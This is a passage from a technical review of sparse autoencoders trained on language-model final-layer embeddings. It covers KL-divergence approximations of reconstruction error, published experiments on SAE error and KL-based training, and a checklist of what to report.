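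The paper defends its longer route as an explanation of why language models generalise, because the bound depends on the number of latents in use instead of the number of weights. This is hard to accept because the theorem takes the trained backbone as given, so it can't explain why training produced a good one. The pool is also large, holding 24,390 of the 24,576 latents in GPT-2. There are far fewer ways to leave out 186 latents than the term $P \ln(em/P)$ allows for, so an exact count would reduce the 6.96 bits to about 1.5.

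### What the later framework changes

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, who also wrote the earlier paper, have since dropped the claim to explain generalisation. Their new certificate addresses a narrower question, which is whether the reconstruction preserves enough of the backbone's predictions to support a useful bound on its risk:

$$R_{\text{backbone}} \le \hat{R} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\big[\hat{\eta} + 2\,s(0, 3) + s(0, 6)\big]$$

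The function $s$ is the same as before. The main change is that the new bound drops $C$, the penalty for choosing the pool. They choose the pool on separate text before drawing the test sample, so the bound needs no correction for that choice. They keep the penalty as an optional stress test, now with the exact count. The new bound also accounts for sampling error in $\hat{\eta}$, which the old one omitted, and replaces $B$ with $\Delta$, the slightly smaller difference between the highest and lowest possible loss.

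At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 sequences, the new certificate is 7.92 bits, or 13.74 with the optional penalty. A uniform guess has a loss of 16.97 bits. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the backbone gives 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal again acknowledge that this bound is tighter, but point out that it gives no information about the SAE.

More test data would not bring the certificate down from 7.92 to the backbone's actual loss of about 5.3. Even with unlimited data, the certificate at layer 30 would be 7.17. A reconstruction usually makes predictions worse, so the substitute's loss already includes the gap, and the certificate adds it again.

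A valid certificate shows only that the predictions are better than a uniform guess, which is a low bar, and they can still differ greatly from the backbone's. With 450,000 sequences, layer 20 passes even with the optional penalty, but its reconstruction agrees with the backbone's top token at only 36% of positions. For someone who wants to use a final-layer SAE, the loss increase with a confidence interval is easier to interpret, and the certificate adds little to it.

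### What to report

Many of the published figures above are hard to compare because some detail of the test is missing. A result for a final-layer SAE should include at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Layer | The block number, the total number of blocks, and whether counting starts at 0 |
| Point | Whether the vector enters the last block, leaves it, or comes from after the final normalisation |
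| L0 | The value measured on the test text, not the training target |
| Width | The number of latents, and how many of them are ever active |
| Text | Its source and sequence length, the number of tokens in training and testing, and any positions left out |
| Baseline | The vector behind loss recovered (zero, the mean or something else) and the loss it gives |
| Loss increase | Both losses to at least two decimal places, in nats or bits, and any smoothing |
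| Loss recovered | The formula, since several scores have similar names |
| KL divergence | The average and a high percentile, so that a few badly damaged predictions remain visible |
| Top-1 agreement | The share of positions, ideally also for those where the backbone was confident |
| Uncertainty | An interval from resampling whole documents, because neighbouring positions are not independent |

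## Why equal errors cost different amounts, and how to reduce the cost

Squared error is the same for two errors of equal length, whichever way they point, but the output layer is far more sensitive to some directions than others. For a vector taken after the final normalisation, a formula gives approximately how much a small error in any direction harms prediction. The formula explains how a reconstruction can have a low FVU and still give poor predictions, and it suggests a training loss to use instead of squared error.

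### From an error in the vector to an error in the prediction

When the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, the logit of token $v$ changes by $\delta_v = -u_v \cdot e$, where $u_v$ is the token's row of $W_U$ and $e = x - \hat{x}$. The softmax turns the shifted logits into

$$q_v = \frac{p_v\, e^{\delta_v}}{\sum_w p_w\, e^{\delta_w}}$$

(The $e$ with an exponent is the usual constant, not the error.) Taking the logarithm of $p_v/q_v$ and averaging it over the tokens, weighted by $p_v$, gives the KL divergence:

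$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln \sum_v p_v\, e^{\delta_v} - \sum_v p_v\, \delta_v$$

This is exact for errors of any size. If the logit changes are small, we can expand the exponential and the logarithm and keep terms up to the second order. The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_v p_v\, \delta_v^2 - \Big(\sum_v p_v\, \delta_v\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

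The KL divergence is therefore about half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the backbone's own next-token probabilities. An error produces a large KL divergence if it changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts.

Suppose the output layer has the rows (2, 0), (0, 0) and (−2, 0), and the embedding is (1, 1). The logits are 2, 0 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

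| Reconstruction | Squared error | Exact KL (nats) | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.116 | 0.079 |
| (1.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.079 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.01 | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |

The top three reconstructions have the same squared error. The error along the second axis doesn't affect the predictions, because every row of the output layer has a zero there. Shrinking the first coordinate by 0.5 has a cost of 0.116 nats. The formula underestimates this cost by about a third, but it is accurate to within 10% for an error of 0.1. It also gives the same value for shrinking and stretching, although the cost of shrinking is twice as high here.

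The cost of an error also depends on the position. At the embedding (0, 1), where all three tokens are equally likely, lowering the first coordinate by 0.5 costs 0.31 nats. At (3, 1), where the backbone gives the first token a probability of 0.998, the same change costs only 0.002. No fixed list of important directions can therefore be right for every position, but we can compute an average. In matrix form, the formula is

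$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} G\, e, \qquad G = W_U^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)\, W_U$$

where $e$ is the error vector again. Averaging $G$ over many positions gives a single $d \times d$ matrix, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which errors cost most on average. One could weight the squared error by this matrix during training, which would approximate the KL divergence without computing a logit for every token. The approximation would be poor where errors are large or where a position differs a lot from the average.

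### Directions the output layer cannot see

An error does not affect the predicted probabilities if it changes every logit by the same amount. In the example, an error along the second axis changes every logit by zero. If the rows were (2, 5), (0, 5) and (−2, 5) instead, the same error would lower every logit by 2.5, and the softmax would cancel the change.

In a real backbone, $W_U$ has far more rows than columns, so a change to the vector in any direction usually changes the logits at least slightly, though the effect can be very small. Sun and colleagues found dense latents along the ten least effective directions in Gemma-2-2B, which shows that an SAE can devote latents to this part of the vector. When an SAE reconstructs $x$, such latents barely affect the prediction, but including them lowers the squared error.

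*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves that good next-token predictions do not constrain the hidden vector in such directions. In one construction, part of the vector follows a random walk that the output layer ignores. The predictions are the best possible even though that part drifts further and further. An SAE would have to use latents to track the walk to get a low FVU, which would not improve the next-token predictions.

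### Comparing SAE errors with random ones

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. The experiment used Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs and 2 million tokens of text, split into 128-token sequences. At each layer in turn, Gurnee replaced the residual-stream vectors with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. For comparison, Gurnee then replaced each vector with a random one at the same distance from the original as its reconstruction.

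The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors did, depending on the layer, and raised the next-token loss two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the difference didn't come from a few positions with very high KL. It didn't come from shrinkage either, because rescaling the original vectors to the length of their reconstructions caused almost no divergence, and rescaling the reconstructions to the original length didn't help.

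Errors at neighbouring positions might also have reinforced each other, so Gurnee repeated the test with a replacement at a single position. The KL divergence at that position was still more than twice as high for the reconstruction as for the random vector. At one layer in the middle of the network, Gurnee compared each reconstruction with 500 random vectors. Some reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random vector, and others were far worse.

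Gurnee offered several possible explanations.

- Random vectors may be too easy a comparison. If the backbone uses only half of the dimensions, half of a random error's squared length falls where it does no harm.
- The SAE may leave out signals that are present nearly everywhere because they are expensive to represent sparsely. In GPT-2 small, representing a token's position in the text takes about 20 dimensions.
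- Some of the information may not have the form of directions that add up, in which case a sparse sum can't capture it well.
- The SAEs may have had too little training, or GPT-2 may be unusual.

Another suggestion is that the SAE finds roughly the right directions but gets the activations slightly wrong. Its errors would then point along directions that the backbone uses and do more damage than errors in arbitrary directions.

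Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) report in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap disappeared in two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, which replaced the random direction with the difference between two randomly chosen activations. SAE errors therefore seem no more harmful than other changes in the directions along which real vectors vary. They are still more harmful than an error of the same length spread evenly over all dimensions, so judging them by length alone underestimates the damage.

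The KL formula shows how the same effect could arise after the final normalisation. A random error of length $r$ costs about $r^2\, \mathrm{tr}(G)/2d$ on average, because it spreads evenly over the eigenvectors of $G$. In the two-dimensional example, the formula gives an average cost of about 0.04 nats for a random error of length 0.5, half the cost of an equally long error along the first axis. If a share $s$ of the eigenvalues of $G$ were equal and positive and the rest were zero, errors confined to the directions with positive eigenvalues would cost $1/s$ times as much as random errors of the same length. A ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 would then correspond to a share of 45% to 22%.

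However, these ratios do not apply to the last layer, because the altered vectors in Gurnee's experiment still passed through later blocks, which can amplify some errors and suppress others. The comparison is easy to repeat at the last layer with stored embeddings. For each SAE error, one computes the exact KL divergence, then does the same for a random vector and for a difference between two embeddings, both rescaled to the error's length.

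### What the error consists of

Researchers sometimes call the part of a vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct its dark matter. Engels and colleagues asked how much of it a simple linear map could predict. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original vector:

$$e = \underbrace{B x}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - B x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

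Here $x$ is the vector at whichever layer the SAE uses. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 vectors and tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage would make the predicted error point the same way as $x$, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

They compared SAEs of different widths (numbers of latents), all with an L0 near 60, at layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B. As width increased, the nonlinear error stayed at about 12% of the variance, and the total FVU approached a floor of 0.186. The table gives the values of their fitted curve at two widths.

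| Part of the FVU | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears as the dictionary grows | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Linear error that remains at any width | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total | 0.311 | 0.219 |

The fit assumes that the trend continues beyond the widest SAE available. If it does, the missing features account for only 15% of the error at a million latents.

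When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors separately, the one for the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. They also kept the original SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for which latents to use. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

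They also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, and each part restored next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size. That result depends on the 21 blocks after layer 20, so we can infer little from it about the last layer. The split doesn't involve later blocks, but its proportions may still differ from layer to layer. At other depths the nonlinear error shrank somewhat as the dictionary grew. A linear map predicted the length of the error very well over most of the network, but much less well in the last few layers.

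One could refit $B$ after the final normalisation and compute the logit changes from each part, $W_U B x$ and $W_U(e - Bx)$. The KL divergence doesn't split exactly between these changes, because the variance formula includes their covariance.

### More latents, or more active ones

A wider dictionary or a larger $k$ can reduce the added next-token loss, but widening alone can't bring it below the floor described above. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Neither widening the dictionary from 46,080 to 76,800 latents nor doubling the training text noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and next-token loss.

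Using more active latents reduces the loss increase. In the same study, two ordinary SAEs for the vector that enters block 10 (the eleventh of twelve) had L0 values of 75 and 163, and they increased the loss by 0.202 and 0.122 nats respectively. However, the second SAE leaves more than twice as many active latents to explain for each prediction, and a very large $k$ makes the latents themselves harder to interpret.

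### Training on the prediction itself

Braun and colleagues argue that squared error makes an SAE use its capacity on features that hardly affect the output. They instead keep the backbone frozen and train end-to-end SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the backbone's predictions with and without the reconstruction, plus an L1 penalty. A variant adds the squared error of the vectors at all later layers to the loss, so that the reconstruction leads to similar computations as well as similar predictions.

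They trained all the versions on about 400 million tokens. The table compares SAEs with similar L0. Each vector is the input to the numbered block, counting from 0.

| Block | Training loss | L0 | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error | 18.4 | 0.101 |
| 2 | KL | 18.6 | 0.043 |
| 2 | KL and later layers | 17.9 | 0.039 |
| 6 | Squared error | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| 6 | KL | 39.7 | 0.099 |
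| 6 | KL and later layers | 36.8 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Squared error | 74.9 | 0.202 |
| 10 | KL | 62.3 | 0.131 |
| 10 | KL and later layers | 70.2 | 0.144 |

Training on KL divergence cut the loss increase by 57% at blocks 2 and 6, and by 35% at block 10 with somewhat fewer active latents. At block 10, an SAE trained this way did almost as well with 62 active latents as the ordinary SAE did with 163. Three layers are too few to establish a trend towards the end of the network, and none of the vectors tested is a final-layer embedding.

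At these layers, training with this method took 2 to 3.5 times as long. SAEs trained on KL alone also reconstructed the vectors at later layers much worse, so the backbone was reaching similar predictions through different intermediate vectors. Runs with different random seeds produced quite different features. Adding the later layers to the loss largely fixed the reconstruction and seed problems.

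On $x$, there are no later blocks to offer a different route, and training needs gradients through the output layer only. For one position, the gradient with respect to the reconstruction is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial \hat{x}} = W_U^{\top}(q - p)$$

With the three output rows from the example and the reconstruction (0.5, 0.5), this gradient is (−0.55, 0), so training raises the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The gradient of the squared error is (−1, −1), which corrects both equally. KL training therefore corrects only errors that affect the output layer's predictions, but it lets the reconstruction drift in directions that don't affect them. Adding a small squared-error term prevents this drift.

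The extra computation is moderate. In GPT-2 small, $W_U$ has 38.6 million weights and an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 25 million. Computing both sets of logits and the gradient adds about 116 million multiplications per position to the SAE's own 75 million or so, so training needs roughly 2.5 times as much arithmetic. Memory is a bigger concern, because one set of logits for a batch of 4,096 positions takes 823 MB at 4 bytes per number. One can still store, shuffle and reuse the embeddings for several SAEs, unlike at a middle layer.

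The closest published precedent is *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), which trains a sparse code at every layer. The last layer's code is trained only on the KL divergence, through the frozen output layer. Its encoder reads the vector that enters the last block and its decoder predicts the vector that leaves it, so it is not quite an SAE on the final-layer embedding. With 32 active latents, the KL divergence averaged 0.048 over all layers of eight models, compared with 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs. These averages don't show how well the last layer did.

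### A short fine-tune at the end

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit doesn't require training on KL from the start. One trains the SAE on squared error as usual and switches to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

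The code recomputes $\alpha$ for every batch and treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient. Without $\alpha$, the two terms could differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the backbone and layer. Balancing the terms also keeps the total loss on its old scale, so an existing sparsity penalty still has about the right strength. The learning rate starts at 0.00005 and falls steadily to zero.

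The fine-tune reduced the loss increase by 20% to 50% in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. For Gemma SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same text in about half the time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and had not finished converging. With 160, training on squared error alone was about as good as full end-to-end training, so KL may help less when more latents are active.

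Much of the error seems easy to correct. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a middle layer, Karvonen left the SAE unchanged and added a small trainable correction to its output. The correction achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning, but adding it after fine-tuning gave almost no further improvement. Adding a rank-2 matrix to each of the SAE's weight matrices also achieved more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

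The time saved by fine-tuning matters less at the last layer. At a middle layer, full KL training needs extra passes through the backbone, and Karvonen estimates that collecting the vectors can take up to 48 times as much computation when training six SAEs. Training on $x$ doesn't need those extra passes. Fine-tuning is still a sensible place to start, because it works on an existing SAE and lets one compare its latents directly before and after.

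### Preserving what a new classifier could use

KL training protects the predictions of the frozen output layer. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, tries to protect the predictions of linear classifiers refitted on the reconstruction. For a batch of $n$ vectors, the rows of $X$, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) turns any list of target values $y$ into the predictions $K_X\, y$:

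$$K_X = X\big(X^{\top} X + n\lambda I\big)^{-1} X^{\top}$$

The training loss adds the difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{X}}$ to the ordinary squared error, which changes the penalty for losing a direction. Suppose $n\lambda = 1$ and two directions have total squared sizes of 100 and 4 in the batch. Squared error penalizes losing the larger one 25 times as much as losing the smaller one. The added term's penalties are much closer, at $(100/101)^2 \approx 0.98$ and $(4/5)^2 = 0.64$, because both directions are large enough for a regression to use.

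Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on the output of block 8 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and a target of 32 active. The new loss reduced the difference between the regressions' predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% on average, without lowering reconstruction accuracy. However, some targets became harder to predict from the reconstruction, and each optimisation step took about 21% longer.

The new term brought little benefit to the frozen backbone. The KL divergence on ordinary text passed a test for not being meaningfully worse, but the model did worse at completing sentences with the right name. This is consistent with what the term measures. It would be zero if the SAE rotated every vector in the same way, because a refitted classifier could undo the rotation. Only the squared-error term prevents such a rotation, which would make the frozen output layer produce nonsense.

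The method therefore suits a refitted next-token classifier better than the frozen output layer. Users can also specify in advance which targets matter. On an artificial dataset, doing this for a group of targets reduced their median distortion by 25.3% compared with squared error alone. The backbone's logits would be natural targets at the last layer, but Deshpande did not test this.

### Changing the output layer, or keeping the error

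Refitting the output layer can correct systematic errors without changing the SAE. Hong's analysis shows that if the reconstruction is an invertible linear transformation of the embedding, $\hat{x} = Tx$, the new output layer $W_U T^{-1}$ gives exactly the original predictions. It also shows that no output layer can distinguish between embeddings that have the same reconstruction.

Suppose two equally common contexts have next-token probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the SAE reconstructs both as the same vector. The best single prediction for both is (0.5, 0.5), which has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from each original. Refitting can lower the divergence to that value but no further.

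Karvonen's small corrections suggest how much refitting might achieve. One of them replaces $\hat{x}$ with $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, where $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices. Applied to $x$, this correction would be equivalent to changing the output layer to $W_U(I + UV)$, so it is a restricted form of refitting. At the middle layer, it captured about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning. A full refit at the last layer could do better or worse. Refitting would also change the predictor, whereas fine-tuning the SAE keeps the backbone intact.

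Saving the error $e$ and adding it back to the reconstruction is the only remedy that restores every prediction exactly, because the output layer then receives $\hat{x} + e = x$. Researchers who trace how a model computes an answer often do this at middle layers and treat the error as an extra component, called an error node. They can then remove a latent and measure its effect without also changing what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

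Adding the error back makes the predictions exact, but the latents may still explain only part of them. Karvonen notes that error nodes are often among the most important contributors to the result. In the example with the reconstruction (0.5, 1), the latents supply logits of 1, 0 and −1 and the error supplies another 1, 0 and −1, so the latents would explain only half of the logit difference between any two tokens. The error is also a dense vector with $d$ entries, so including it makes the description no longer sparse. Adding the error is most useful together with one of the other remedies, since the error term contributes less to the prediction when the SAE has a lower KL divergence.

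### Does training for prediction make the latents worse?

A fair objection to KL training is that the latents should describe the backbone's vector as well as reproduce its output. Some evidence supports this objection. When Karvonen trained on KL alone, the next-token loss was almost the same as with the mixed loss, but the squared error was much worse. SAEs trained end to end also scored lower than ordinary ones on several tests in SAEBench, a collection of SAE benchmarks. These included tests of feature absorption and of whether removing a few latents affects one concept without affecting others.

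Fine-tuning had mixed effects on the same benchmarks at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. ReLU SAEs improved at representing concepts with single latents and at changing one attribute of a subject without changing others, but got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. Karvonen suspects that some of the decline comes from training on neighbouring positions in the same text, which KL training requires at a middle layer. Using 16 times as many texts per batch made little difference, which is some evidence against that explanation. Training on shuffled embeddings at the last layer would avoid the problem.

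Braun and colleagues found no loss of interpretability when they trained SAEs on KL and also matched later layers. They sampled about 200 latents from each SAE and, like Cunningham and colleagues, scored them by how well a language model's descriptions predicted their activity. At similar L0, these SAEs and ordinary ones had equal average scores. At a similar loss increase, the KL-trained latents scored higher at blocks 2 and 6, and the scores did not differ significantly at block 10. On $x$, the closest equivalent to this training is the mixture of KL and squared error.

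Low squared error also doesn't guarantee faithful latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only the most frequent 9% of the features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when training is short, reconstruction error can level off while dictionaries from different seeds still have little in common.

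Karvonen also points out that the benchmarks give higher scores to features that are easy to separate and name, while the features the language model uses may be more entangled. A lower score could therefore mean that the SAE is worse or that it represents the model's entangled features more accurately, and the benchmarks can't distinguish between the two.

How much weight squared error should get in the loss of an SAE on $x$ depends on the SAE's purpose. If the goal is only to explain the next-token distribution, errors in directions that don't affect the output layer's result are acceptable. Squared error should get more weight if the goal is to learn everything the final-layer embedding contains, since those errors then matter too. In either case, one can measure the effect of the mixed loss by training one SAE on squared error, fine-tuning a copy on the mixed loss, and comparing their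 FVU, KL divergence and latents at the same L0.
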